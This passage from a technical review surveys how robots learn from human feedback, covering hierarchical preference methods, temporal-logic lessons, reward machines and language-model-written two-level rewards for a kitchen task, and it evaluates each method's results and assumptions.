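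People who judge proposed subgoals in this way may ask too much of the robot. An annotator might always prefer "egg in the sink" to "gripper above the egg", even when the robot has only just begun training and can only move its gripper above the egg. MENTOR therefore penalises subgoals further than a distance $k$ from the current state. In the four-room maze, straight-line distance is misleading because a wall may block the way, so a second model estimates how many steps it would take to reach a subgoal. This model learns to treat subgoals the robot failed to reach as very distant. The program regularly tests the lower level and raises $k$ if the lower level often succeeds, or lowers $k$ if it mostly fails.

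In six simulated tasks, MENTOR learned faster and more consistently than the baseline methods. The researchers also varied the amount of feedback. Without feedback, the agent took an average of 3,522 episodes to reach full success. With ten comparisons every hundred episodes, about 180 in all, it took 1,820. With fifty comparisons every 25 episodes, roughly 2,800 in all, it took 1,406, so about 180 comparisons were enough for most of the benefit.

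A script supplied most of these comparisons. People also supplied some in two of the tasks, pushing a block and navigating the four rooms, and their answers differed from the script's 10% to 20% of the time. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to human error, but in the pushing task the script simply chose whichever subgoal was closer to the final goal, so people may sometimes have had good reasons to differ. The agents learned about as fast from human answers as from scripted ones, but the researchers ran the human version only once per task and the scripted version five times.

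MENTOR keeps human feedback away from the lower level, because errors in that feedback could stop the robot from reaching its subgoals. This avoids the confusion between levels, but it also means the trainer can't teach the robot how to carry an egg. At best, the trainer could favour subgoals that happen to lie on a safe path.

### Judges who can assess only short pieces

A person may also be unable to judge a complete run because it is too long. *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) examines what such a person can still teach. In its model, a run consists of $H_h$ subtasks of $H_l$ steps each, and people can reliably judge only sequences no longer than the larger of these two numbers. With eight subtasks of thirty steps, someone could judge the steps within one subtask, or the sequence of eight subtask choices, but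 not all 240 steps. Similarly, one person could judge an essay's outline and others its separate arguments.

Yan and Lipton first suppose that people give numerical ratings, from 0 to 1 for each step. The agent learns each subtask from these ratings plus a bonus $\kappa$ for ending in the right place:

$$r_l(s',a') = r(s',a') + \kappa \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{last step of the subtask and } s' = g(s,a)]$$

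Here $g(s,a)$ is the goal state for the upper level's choice $a$ in state $s$. The bonus is at least $2H_hH_l$, or 480 in this example. Since the ratings for a whole run can't exceed 240, the robot never gains by driving well to the wrong place. The bonus also deals with the shifting upper level. It pushes the lower level towards its goals, so the upper level can plan as if every subtask ended exactly at its goal, without using early failures to estimate where subtasks end.

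The main result concerns regret, which is the total reward the agent loses while learning, compared with the best two-level policy for the given goals. Up to logarithmic factors,

$$\text{total regret} \lesssim \sum_i \Big[\text{regret bound for subtask } i + H_h H_l \sqrt{N_i}\,\Big]$$

where $N_i$ is the number of attempts at subtask $i$. The losses from separate subtasks add up instead of multiplying. With a standard learning algorithm for the subtasks, total regret grows with the square root of the number of runs, so a hundred times as many runs cut the average loss per run to about a tenth. Nobody has to rate the upper level's choices, because the agent can add up the step ratings for each subtask.

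Adding up ratings to compare subtasks works only if a rating means the same thing in every subtask. If trainers compare each action with the agent's usual behaviour, which is the assumption behind COACH, the ratings average about zero for both egg trips and apple trips, so their sums can't be used to tell which trip is worth more.

Yan and Lipton reach a different conclusion when people only compare two pieces of behaviour. Suppose a person compares egg routes with egg routes and apple routes with apple routes, and that the trips have one of these two sets of values:

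| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Egg, clear of the stool | 8 | 8 |
| Egg, close to the stool | 6 | 6 |
| Apple, direct route | 5 | 11 |
| Apple, roundabout route | 3 | 9 |

The better route scores 2 points more than the other in both cases, so the person gives each answer as often in one case as in the other. But the robot should choose the egg in case A and the apple in case B, and if it picks one without further information, it loses 3 points in one of the cases. More comparisons of routes won't help. Yan and Lipton prove that, for any deterministic method of learning the upper-level policy from lower-level comparisons alone, the regret on some task doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate.

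In such tasks, people have to compare sequences of choices as well. But lower-level comparisons can be enough if they reveal everything that matters at the upper level. For instance, if a trip's value depends only on its length and its distance from the stool, weighted the same way for every item, the robot can learn the weights from egg trips and apply them to apple trips. When this is possible, Yan and Lipton recommend not asking for upper-level comparisons, since the agent learns at least as fast without them.

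A person who does compare sequences of choices has to imagine how the robot will carry them out. Yan and Lipton consider two forms of the question:

- "Which plan is better, given how the robot now performs each subtask?" The answers are unbiased, but the judge has to keep track of the robot's changing skills.
- "Which plan would be better if the robot performed each subtask perfectly?" This is easier to answer, but the answers may not suit a robot that still makes mistakes.

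How quickly the error falls with the number of lower-level comparisons, $N_l$, depends on the question annotators are asked. This part of the error shrinks as $N_l^{-1/2}$ if the question is about current performance and as $N_l^{-1/4}$ if it is about perfect performance, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons in the first case and sixteen times as many in the second. MENTOR's annotators answer something close to the easier question, and its distance limit compensates for their tendency to demand too much.

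These results depend on several assumptions:

- Someone has already divided the task into subtasks with known goals, and for every subtask there is a policy that always reaches the goal. If an egg sometimes slips from even the best grip, this is false. The guarantee is also relative to the given goals, so a poor division limits what the robot can achieve.
- People judge short pieces reliably. For comparisons, the theory assumes that the probability of preferring one piece depends on the difference between their total rewards.
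- In the comparison setting, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and instructions can make people give enough weight to reaching the goal.
- The underlying reward is flat. To teach alternation, the state would have to include the last delivery, and a judge who watches only one trip would need to know what it was.

The paper contains proofs but no experiments, and nobody seems to have tested the theory with human judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) assumes the opposite, that a person can grade a whole run. The "levels" in its title are the grades, not parts of a task. Its algorithm's regret also grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so this kind of guarantee doesn't require dividing the task when runs are short enough to grade.

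Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, prove a related result without human feedback. Their agent learns both levels at once, and they give conditions under which it needs only a moderate number of episodes. Roughly, as the agent gets closer to the best way of doing a subtask, the subtask's effects must get closer to those of the best way, so all the best ways must have the same effects. This condition fails if the robot can deliver an egg equally well by two routes that leave the robot in different places, because the upper level can't predict where its next subtask will start.

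## Teaching a complex task as a series of simpler ones

Dog trainers build long tricks out of short ones. On one training website, fetching a drink from the fridge comes after eight simpler tricks. Wang, Trimbach and colleagues (2020) took this as their model in *Teaching a Robot Tasks of Arbitrary Complexity via Human Feedback*. A human trainer marks every action of a simulated robot as "good" or "bad" and can send no other signal. The robot uses the marks to infer which of several candidate rules the trainer is teaching. Each rule it learns can then become part of a longer rule in a later lesson.

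The robot never adds up the marks, so it gains nothing by repeating a loop of actions. The trainer also signals when each lesson begins and ends. A "bad" in a lesson that covers only the stool is unlikely to be about the order of the items.

### Rules about time

The candidate rules are formulas in linear temporal logic, which computer scientists also use to specify how programs should behave. A formula starts from propositions, which are statements such as "the robot is at the table" that are true or false at each moment. It combines them with "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$), "not" ($\neg$) and "if … then" ($\rightarrow$), and with three operators about the future:

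- $\Diamond x$, "eventually x", means that $x$ is true now or at some later moment.
- $\Box x$, "always x", means that $x$ is true now and at every later moment.
- $x \,\mathsf{U}\, y$, "x until y", means that $x$ stays true until $y$ becomes true, and that $y$ does become true at some point.

Rules for the kitchen robot could look like this, with "apple" and "egg" true only at the step when such an item goes into the sink:

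| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Deliver an egg | $\Diamond\, egg$ |
| Keep eggs away from the stool | $\Box(carryingEgg \rightarrow \neg nearStool)$ |
| Deliver an egg before any apple | $\neg apple \,\mathsf{U}\, egg$ |
| Never deliver two apples in a row | $\Box\big(apple \rightarrow (apple \,\mathsf{U}\, (\Box\neg apple \lor (\neg apple \,\mathsf{U}\, egg)))\big)$ |

The last formula requires that after an apple goes in, either no other apple ever follows or none follows until an egg has gone in. Alternation requires both this rule and the same rule with apples and eggs swapped.

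A flat reward could rank both alternating orders above the others only if a designer first added the last delivery to the robot's state. With a formula, software automatically adds to the state whatever it must track to evaluate the formula, and a standard planning algorithm then finds the policy most likely to satisfy the formula.

No finite run can confirm an "always", and "eventually" doesn't reward the robot for finishing sooner. Wang and colleagues therefore use a version of the logic in which each operator has a small chance of expiring at every step. An "always" that has held until it expires counts as true, and an "eventually" that hasn't happened by then counts as false. They report a continuation probability of 0.99999, so an operator lasts 100,000 steps on average. A robot that gets to the table sooner is very slightly more likely to succeed, because the "eventually" has had less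 time to expire.

### How a lesson works

Before training starts, the robot has a map of its world, knows what its actions do and has a list of propositions. It also has 17 numbered templates for making new formulas out of known ones. For example, one turns $x$ into $\Diamond x$, and another turns $\Diamond x$ and a formula $Y$ into $\Diamond(x \land Y)$. A lesson then runs as follows:

1. The robot applies the templates to everything it knows, which gives it a list of candidate formulas.
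2. For each action, it counts how many of the leading candidates recommend that action in its current situation. At first, every candidate is in the lead.
3. It takes the action whose count is closest to half of the leading candidates, and the trainer marks the action.
4. Every candidate that disagrees with the mark gets a strike. A candidate disagrees if it recommends an action that the trainer called bad, or doesn't recommend one that the trainer called good. The candidates with the fewest strikes are now in the lead.
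5. When the trainer tries to end the lesson and several candidates are still tied, the robot continues from a new starting position. After ten such restarts, it keeps two of the tied formulas at random.
6. The robot adds what it has learned to its list of known formulas, ready for the next lesson.

During a lesson, the robot therefore picks the action whose mark will give it the most information about the correct formula, rather than the action that would best accomplish the task. If it starts with 64 candidate formulas, each mark rules out half of those remaining, and the trainer makes no mistakes, six marks would be enough to leave one.

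An occasional wrong press doesn't rule out the correct formula, because a formula that falls behind on strikes can retake the lead. Strikes work much like the counts in Advise, except that each one counts against a rule that applies everywhere rather than one action in one state. A few marks beside the stool could therefore teach the kitchen robot to avoid it from every direction.

### The patrol mission

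In one of the experiment's missions, the robot has to go back and forth between a table and a fridge. The formula is $\Box\Diamond(table \land \Diamond fridge)$, which means that at every moment there is still a visit to the table to come, and a visit to the fridge after it. People most often taught it in four lessons:

| Lesson | Formula | What the robot builds it from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Go to the table | $\Diamond table$ | The proposition "table" |
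| 2. Go to the fridge | $\Diamond fridge$ | The proposition "fridge" |
| 3. Go to the table, then the fridge | $\Diamond(table \land \Diamond fridge)$ | Lessons 1 and 2 |
| 4. Keep doing this | $\Box\Diamond(table \land \Diamond fridge)$ | Lesson 3 |

In the third lesson, $\Diamond table$ is still a candidate. Once the robot has reached the table, this formula is satisfied whatever the robot does next, while the correct one requires it to go to the fridge. If the robot steps away from the fridge and the trainer presses "bad", that counts against $\Diamond table$. In the fourth lesson, the old and new formulas differ clearly once the robot has completed a trip, because the old one then allows any action while the new one requires the robot to return to the table.

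A lesson needs some behaviour for the trainer to judge. "The robot is at the table" can't be a lesson by itself, because it is true or false before the robot moves. Wang and colleagues therefore consider only formulas in which every proposition is inside at least one of the three time operators. They prove that the templates can build any such formula through a series of lessons that all meet this condition.

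### Simulated trainers

The researchers first compared their algorithm with TAMER, which predicts the trainer's marks, and COACH, which treats them as comparisons with the robot's usual behaviour. The robot moved around a grid of 25 cells containing a table, a chair, a charger and a fridge. A program acted as the trainer. One version was always right, and another gave wrong marks 32.7% of the time, to match the error rate of the people in a later study.

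The four basic tasks were to avoid the chair, go to the table, reach the charger without touching the table, and start at the fridge and stay there. Wang and colleagues' algorithm learned them with far fewer marks than the other two algorithms, and its advantage grew when the trainer made mistakes.

Five complex missions followed:

- Go to the table, then to the charger, and stay there.
- Go to the charger without hitting the chair or the table.
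- Go to the table and then to the fridge.
- Go to the charger and then to the chair without running into the table along the way.
- Patrol between the table and the fridge.

TAMER and COACH learned none of these. The new algorithm learned all five after the researchers had divided them into lessons.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lessons, because the new algorithm could also plan with a complete map and was given the form of the rules. The researchers gave TAMER and COACH some memory by including in the state the order in which the robot had visited the objects. Even if only first visits count, four objects have 65 possible histories, so the 25 cells become up to 1,625 states. A learner that has to learn the right action for each state separately needs a lot of marks.

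### Staying at the fridge

In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020), twenty people from Mechanical Turk then taught the four basic tasks. The researchers scored each attempt by letting the robot act on the formula it had learned and calculating how often a perfect trainer of the intended task would approve of its actions. They call this share the similarity. Two random formulas have an average similarity of 0.16, while 63 of the 80 attempts reached at least 0.9.

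Most people could teach three of the tasks, but not "start at the fridge and stay there", or $\Box fridge$. Trainers chose where to put the robot, and if they put it anywhere but the fridge, the formula was false from the first moment and no action could make it true. Judging by the logs, people seemed not to know what to press then. Some approved when the robot moved towards the fridge, and the algorithm then failed to learn the task.

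These trainers behaved sensibly, since someone who wants the robot to be at the fridge will naturally approve when it gets closer. The formula for this goal is $\Diamond\Box fridge$, "get to the fridge and then stay", but it wasn't among the candidates because the robot could build it only after learning $\Diamond fridge$ in an earlier lesson. The trainers were marking progress, but the algorithm treated their feedback as judgements of whether each action complied with a rule.

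Where people placed the robot also mattered for the other tasks. Those who succeeded with at least three of the four tasks picked it up and moved it 21 times on average, compared with 9 times for the rest. A new position can distinguish between formulas that agree everywhere the robot has been so far. For the next study, the researchers made the robot move itself whenever too many candidate formulas were left.

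### Teaching whole missions

Another 20 people each received three of the five complex missions, saw an example of a mission divided into lessons, and wrote their own list in English. They then taught the lessons one by one and could revise the list as they went. For every mission, at least 60% of the trainers reached a similarity of 0.9.

A list of lessons is sufficient if the templates can get from each lesson to the next and finally to the mission. This was true of 63.4% of the lists, and 50.1% were also minimal, with no unnecessary lessons. Eleven of the twelve people who taught "table, then fridge" used the three obvious lessons and succeeded. The twelfth left out "go to the fridge", so the correct formula never became a candidate. Another trainer went straight from "go to the charger" to the full mission with the charger, the chair and the table, which was too big a step. Two others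 noticed that the robot wasn't learning a lesson, changed the lesson and completed the mission.

Insufficient lists didn't always lead to failure. In 25 of the 59 attempts, the final mission was closer to its target than at least one of the lessons before it. Perhaps the robot could sometimes build a different formula that led to nearly the same actions.

Wang's thesis also reports two studies of lesson planning alone, each with 20 people. In the first, people wrote lessons for an imaginary household robot. They listed an average of 1.2 steps per mission that the researchers couldn't interpret as a skill, such as "learn the geography of the home". In the second, people chose lessons from a ready-made list, and a program showed them whether their earlier choices had covered the prerequisites. They needed 7.6 attempts per mission, while choosing at random would have taken 21.3, and they wasted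 fewer attempts on the fifth mission than on the first. So people seem able to learn how to order lessons for the robot, at least when they get immediate feedback.

### One mark in three was wrong

People gave 14,505 marks, of which 4,739 (32.7%) disagreed with the formula for the task. Some of these were probably slips or lapses of attention. But the researchers translated the tasks into formulas themselves, so the figure also includes cases where the trainer disagreed with their translation.

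The mission with the charger and the chair shows how this can happen. Its formula is $\neg table \,\mathsf{U}\, (charger \land \Diamond chair)$, which forbids the table only until the robot reaches the charger. A trainer who reads "without running into the table along the way" as covering the whole trip would also press "bad" if the robot hit the table between the charger and the chair. The researchers would count that press as an error if the table were on a shortest route. They also count approval of a slightly roundabout route as an error, because the formula with its expiring operators favours the quickest one.

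The similarity score can hide mistakes in the other direction. The researchers report a score of 0.98 for a robot that goes to the charger while avoiding the table, judged by a trainer who only wants it to reach the charger. The score is high because the two rules call for the same action almost everywhere. The researchers don't report the reverse case, but a robot that had never learned to avoid the table would probably also score well above 0.9 for the same reason. With an egg and a stool, the steps that matter are the few where the rules differ.

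### How far "arbitrary complexity" goes

Wang and colleagues claim in their title that people can teach tasks of arbitrary complexity. They support this with a proof that the number of marks grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. The proof uses a simpler algorithm than the one in the experiments. Suppose the trainer makes at most $n$ mistakes during a lesson, and a run of $m$ steps is enough to tell the correct formula from the others. The robot tests each candidate by following it for $2n+1$ runs:

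- A wrong formula leads to at least one bad action per run. The trainer can overlook at most $n$ of them, so at least $n+1$ strikes remain.
- The correct formula leads to no bad actions, so it gets at most $n$ strikes, all of them by mistake.

With three mistakes, for example, seven runs are enough, because a wrong formula gets at least four strikes and the correct one at most three. The share of wrong marks that this method is certain to tolerate is

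$$\frac{n}{(2n+1)\,m} < \frac{1}{2m}$$

The guarantee requires people to be wrong less than 50% of the time if one step is enough to tell the formulas apart, less than 25% if it takes two steps, and less than 6.25% if it takes eight, which is the distance between opposite corners of the grid. The people in the study were wrong 32.7% of the time, so the guarantee covers them only if one step is enough ($m = 1$). Longer tasks tend to need longer runs, so the guarantee is weakest for the complex tasks the method is meant for.

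The researchers point out that the actual algorithm can tolerate more errors, because each mark tests many formulas at once. The proof also allows for mistakes in the worst possible places. If mistakes were independent and equally likely on every step, enough repetition would expose the wrong formulas at any error rate below 50%. But the trainers who rewarded progress towards the fridge made the same mistake consistently, which repetition can't correct.

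The complexity is also limited to what the designers supplied. The robot knew the map and the effects of its actions in advance, and the designers had chosen the four propositions. In the kitchen, they would have to supply "near the stool" as a proposition with the 1.5-metre limit built in, because trainers couldn't teach the limit by marking examples on either side of it. The researchers based the templates on what people in a pilot study seemed to expect and then revised them heavily, so another setting might need different ones.

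Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the logic can't express ordinary reward maximisation or tasks with certain nested structures. One example is the rule from the discussion of memory that the robot must never deliver more eggs than apples from an endless supply. A formula is also either true or false of a run, so it can't record that passing close to the stool is a smaller fault than repeating an apple.

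### Spoken feedback

In the thesis, Wang extends the method to speech with a system called LING (Learning Interactively from Natural Guidance). The trainer says what the robot should do, and a neural network translates the sentence into several candidate formulas, which are added to formulas from earlier lessons. The robot again picks actions on which the candidates disagree, but each candidate now has a voting weight that rises or falls with the feedback, instead of a count of strikes. The system also spreads each piece of feedback over recent actions, as COACH does. When a lesson ends, the robot stores the sentence with the formula it settled on so it can understand similar commands later.

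Wang tested LING in an apartment because the pandemic had closed the campus. A small household robot called Kuri moved around a grid of 20 cells marked on the living-room floor. In 35 minutes, one participant taught it four missions, including a patrol between the window and the fridge. The lessons got shorter as the robot learned more.

The participant's feedback was much richer than "good" and "bad". She said things like "Turn left, two more steps!", which told the robot what to do and not just what was wrong. But the meaning of "left" depends on where the robot is, so the instruction doesn't translate into a lasting rule. During the third mission, she realised that she had been giving wrong instructions and tried to explain this at length. The network couldn't turn her explanation into correct formulas, so it didn't help, though it did little harm. The trial had one participant and no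 comparison, so it shows that the system runs, but not how well other people could use it.

### Translating the request or judging whole runs

The people in the mission study had already written each lesson in English before they taught it, so the robot may not have needed the marks. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) distinguishes stating a formula (in the logic or in ordinary language) from learning it from examples of good and bad behaviour. Language models have made stating a formula much easier since 2020. Marks are still useful when people can't put what they want into words, or when they want to check that a translation matches what they meant.

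Recent methods that learn formulas from people's judgements often use judgements of complete attempts instead of single actions. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) combines such judgements with demonstrations. The robot keeps a probability for each of several formulas and shows the teacher the attempt whose acceptability is most uncertain.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that doesn't use lessons. The program lists every formula up to a certain length that fits the answers so far. It then finds a run that one formula accepts and another rejects, and asks the teacher whether the run is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula. Judging a whole run avoids the problem with the fridge, because a run that starts somewhere else is unacceptable and nobody has to rate the steps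 towards it.

In tests with a simulated teacher, the program found all 36 target rules, or equivalents of them, when it compared every remaining pair it needed to. It needed 16.2 answers on average when it could make up any run, and 12.5 in four simulated environments. For rules with six parts, like the patrol formula, it generated about 536,000 formulas and finished in roughly a second. Wang and colleagues' lessons are therefore no longer needed to keep the search manageable for a rule of that length. But the list grows quickly, and in one test with a limit of nine parts, it reached 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

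The method depends on a teacher who makes no mistakes, as the simulated teacher did. It permanently discards a formula after one conflicting answer, so a single wrong answer removes the correct formula. If 5% of answers were wrong, independently of each other, only 44% of sessions with 16 answers would be free of errors. At the 32.7% error rate that Wang and colleagues measured for judgements of single actions, only about 0.2% of sessions would be. People may well judge whole runs more reliably than single steps, but Roy and Huang leave tests with people and with wrong answers to future work.

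The program can also ask for hints, such as whether something required is missing. Correct hints reduced the number of answers by up to 16%. With incorrect hints, the program still found every rule when it used them only to decide which formulas to compare first, but its success rate fell to between 54% and 74% when it used them to narrow the search.

Other researchers learn a ranking instead of a single yes-or-no rule. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) infers a person's preferences among several temporal goals. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, study formulas that score how comfortably a run satisfies each requirement, with adjustable weights for the requirements. The weights can't always produce the ranking a person wants. In one example with two requirements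 and four acceptable runs, adjusting the weights can produce at most 7 of the 24 possible rankings. Joining two copies of the formula with "or" makes all 24 possible without changing which runs it accepts.

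## Separate rewards for choosing subtasks and for carrying them out

A temporal-logic formula can keep track of earlier deliveries but can't weigh one fault against another, and a flat reward has the opposite problem. Two methods combine memory with numerical rewards. A reward machine tracks the task's stage and changes the reward accordingly. Hierarchical reward design uses one reward for choosing a subtask and another for the movements within it.

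### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a reward machine as a finite automaton, which is a diagram of a few states joined by arrows. These states are separate from the robot's own state and stand for stages of the task, such as "the last delivery was an apple". A program called the labelling function detects events, such as a delivery. An event can move the machine along an arrow to another state, and the machine's state determines which reward function applies:

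$$u_{t+1} = \delta_u\big(u_t,\, L(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big), \qquad r_t = \delta_r(u_t)(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $u_t$ is the machine's state, $L$ is the labelling function, $\delta_u$ defines the transitions between states, and $\delta_r$ assigns a reward function to each state. In the simplest machines, the reward for each transition is a single number.

The machine for the alternation rule needs three states, one for each possible last delivery:

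| Machine's state | An apple goes into the sink | An egg goes into the sink |
|---|---|---|
| No delivery yet | 0 points, move to "last was an apple" | 0 points, move to "last was an egg" |
| Last was an apple | 0 points, stay | 5 points, move to "last was an egg" |
| Last was an egg | 5 points, move to "last was an apple" | 0 points, stay |

At all other steps, the machine stays where it is and adds no reward. Both alternating orders earn 15 points on top of the task reward, the same as they do when a programmer adds the last delivery to the robot's state by hand.

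The stool rule applies at every step, so it needs a reward function instead of a number on an arrow. After the robot delivers an apple, the next item should be an egg, so the machine can deduct a point for each step within 1.5 metres of the stool. After the robot delivers an egg, the machine needs to deduct points only if the robot is holding another egg. But before the first delivery, either item is acceptable, and no event shows which one the robot is heading for.

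### Learning from the machine's structure

Toro Icarte and colleagues give the learning algorithm the whole machine, not just the rewards it produces. Suppose the robot delivers an egg after an apple and earns 5 points. The algorithm can work out that the same delivery would have earned nothing after another egg or as the first delivery of the run, and it learns from all three versions. The robot therefore doesn't have to learn the way to the sink separately for each state of the machine. This method, called counterfactual experiences, still converges to an optimal policy when the algorithm stores a separate value for every state and action.

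Another of their methods turns each arrow into a subtask, with a policy that tries to trigger the arrow's event as soon as possible. A high-level policy chooses which arrow to follow next. This method tended to learn faster at first but settle on worse behaviour. In one test, a simulated running robot had 1,000 steps to go back and forth between two points as many times as it could. With separate subtasks it completed around 6 laps because it ran at full speed to each point and overshot, whereas counterfactual experiences taught it to slow down in time and it completed 9. Separate subtasks worked better when the robot only had to run past a series of markers to a distant goal, since speed at each marker also helped it reach the goal sooner.

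The same weakness can affect any reward that covers one subtask at a time. If a robot is rewarded only for fetching an egg, it gains nothing by finishing in a good position for the trip to the sink.

Both methods also need more computation. In a Minecraft-like world with ten tasks, training took about 49 minutes with counterfactual experiences and 62 with separate subtasks, compared with 1.3 minutes for an ordinary learner that had the machine's state but didn't use its structure. The ordinary learner made far less progress with the same amount of experience.

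### Getting a machine from a person

The researchers wrote all of these machines themselves. They suggest that a person could instead draw only the diagram and let a program infer the reward function for each state from demonstrations. Evaluative feedback could be used similarly. For example, if TAMER's model also took the machine's state as input, it could learn separate predictions for the halfway state after an apple and after an egg. But the person would still have to know that the last delivery is what matters.

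Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, infer the diagram as well by asking a teacher to compare sequences of events. Suppose the teacher judges whether the latest delivery was of the right kind. "Apple" and "egg" are equally good first deliveries, but if an apple follows each, "egg, apple" is better than "apple, apple". The two first deliveries must therefore lead to different states. "Apple" and "egg, apple" can share a state because they are equally good and remain so whatever follows.

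The REMAP algorithm gives each sequence an unknown value, merges the values of sequences that tie and records which is larger when they don't. It then finds numbers that fit these answers and proposes a machine. The teacher must either approve the machine or name a sequence it gets wrong and give the correct value. With such a teacher, REMAP is guaranteed to find the smallest correct machine, and the number of questions grows only polynomially. Few people could check a whole machine, so another version tests it on sampled sequences and finds a machine that is probably close to correct. Both versions assume that the teacher is consistent and that the possible events and reward values are known in advance.

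Demonstrations can also show that a task needs memory, for example if someone in the halfway state takes an apple on some runs and an egg on others. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers reward machines from behaviour, with a patrol through several rooms as an example. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay use even less information, without rewards, event labels or machine states. Their program can request continuations of particular runs to get the data it needs. So far they have demonstrated it only in grid worlds. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) finds sub-goals by clustering images from camera recordings of an expert, for instance one building a pyramid.

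Language models can write a reward machine from a description of the task. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a text description and an image of the environment. GPT-4o wrote the machine, the Python code that detects the events, and a short instruction for each of the machine's states. A second model criticised this output and GPT-4o revised it, and a person could then approve or correct it. The agent received a numerical encoding of the current instruction, so what it learned from "pick up a blue key" could help with "pick up a red key".

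On three difficult grid puzzles involving keys, doors and obstacles, their agent earned nearly the maximum reward, while the other methods made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world, it learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. These tests measured whether the agent reached a goal, so they provide little evidence about extra wishes such as alternation. When the researchers had open models write machines for 1,000 tasks, larger models did so more reliably, but a language model judged whether the machines were correct.

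*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) also uses reward machines to state tasks, such as reaching a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that isn't a triangle. Outside a simulator, these machines only work if something recognises the events. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume perfect detection and acknowledge that this is often unrealistic. If the kitchen robot follows the order apple, egg, apple, egg and the detector misses the first egg, the machine registers apple, apple, egg, and the robot gets 5 points for alternation instead of 15. *RM-VLM* (2026) addresses this by treating event labels as fallible. A language model writes the machine, and a second model that can interpret images marks the steps of each recorded episode at which an event occurs.

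### A reward for each level

Qian and colleagues start from the subtasks instead of the events. The robot already has a task reward for deliveries and a separate reward $r_p$ for completing whichever subtask it is on. The designer adds one term at each level for the person's wishes:

$$r_L = r_p + \tilde r_L$$

$$r_H = r_{opt} + \tilde r_H$$

As before, $r_L$ scores the movements during the current subtask $o$, and $r_H$ scores the choice of $o$ after the previous subtask $o^-$. The term $r_{opt}$ is the robot's expected task reward during $o$.

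For the kitchen, a language model in the study wrote these two terms, where $d(s)$ is the distance to the stool in metres:

$$\tilde r_L(s,o,a) = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if } o \text{ is "fetch egg" or "deliver egg" and } d(s) < 1.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$\tilde r_H(o^-,s,o) = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } o \text{ fetches a different kind from the one } o^- \text{ delivered} \\ -2 & \text{if } o \text{ fetches the same kind while the other is still on the table} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

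Suppose the robot has already delivered an apple. It then chooses "fetch egg" and spends three steps too close to the stool. The choice earns 8 points and the movements lose 6. The 6-point penalty affects how the robot learns to fetch eggs, but doesn't count against the decision to fetch one. With a flat reward, the penalty would also reduce the reward for that decision, and the robot might learn to avoid fetching eggs.

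This separation also has a drawback. If every route to the eggs passed the stool, the upper level would never learn that fetching apples avoids it. The 8 points for alternating and the 2-point penalty for each step near the stool are never added together, so they don't determine which of the two wishes matters more.

Two-level rewards and reward machines also have different kinds of memory. The high-level reward depends on only one previous subtask. If there were more fruit, it couldn't express the rule "never deliver three apples in a row", because it would have no record of the delivery before last. A reward machine can express this rule with three states, for zero, one or two apples in a row. But the low-level reward depends on the subtask the robot has chosen, so it can penalise the robot for being close to the stool on the way to the first egg.

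### From an English description to reward code

L2HR, short for Language to Hierarchical Rewards, is Qian and colleagues' method for obtaining the two extra terms from a written description. The prompt describes the task and the approximate size of its rewards, and includes parts of the simulator's code, the available subtasks and actions, the person's wishes and some programming advice. The method then works as follows:

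1. A language model writes several candidates for the low-level term.
2. A program discards code that has syntax errors or uses variables that the reward isn't allowed to use.
3. The researchers train a set of low-level policies with each remaining candidate and keep those that complete the subtasks well enough.
4. The language model writes candidates for the high-level term, and the program checks their code in the same way.
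5. The researchers train a high-level policy with each remaining candidate, on top of one of the low-level policies from step 3.
6. They keep the pairs of rewards whose robots earn enough task reward.

Steps 3 and 6 filter out rewards that interfere with the task, such as a huge penalty near the stool that could teach the robot never to leave the table. But the filters don't test whether the robot follows the person's wishes, so a robot that clears the table but ignores the alternation rule would pass. Someone still has to watch the remaining robots and choose one.

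### Three tasks

The study used GPT-4o to write three batches of eight candidates for each configuration, 24 in all. It compared two-level rewards with flat ones in three simulated tasks:

- In Rescue World, a robot collects food and medical supplies on a grid. It should finish delivering one type before it starts on the other, and keep out of danger zones while carrying supplies.
- iTHOR is the kitchen task with the apples, eggs and stool.
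- In Kitchen, a version of the cooking game Overcooked, the agent makes a salad and should chop the tomato first, then the onion, then the lettuce. Ready-made programs control its movements, so there is only a high-level reward to write.

The researchers counted an agent as expert-level on a wish if it earned the maximum possible score for that wish. The percentages cover only agents that completed the task.

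| Task and wish | Flat rewards | Two-level rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue World: one type at a time | 12.50% | 76.92% |
| Rescue World: danger zones | 62.50% | 76.92% |
| Rescue World: both | 12.50% | 69.23% |
| iTHOR: alternation | 0% | 87.50% |
| iTHOR: stool | 0% | 75.00% |
| iTHOR: both | 0% | 62.50% |
| Kitchen: chopping order | 10.00% | 92.86% |

The two ordering rules in Rescue World and iTHOR depend on the last delivery, which the flat reward had no access to. The language model sometimes made up a variable for it. One of the printed flat rewards for Rescue World sets the last delivery to −1, with a comment that it should be inferred from context, and never updates it. The comparison on these rules therefore partly measures the effect of having access to the last delivery. A flat reward with the last delivery as an extra input, or a reward machine, would have been a fairer baseline,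 but the study included neither.

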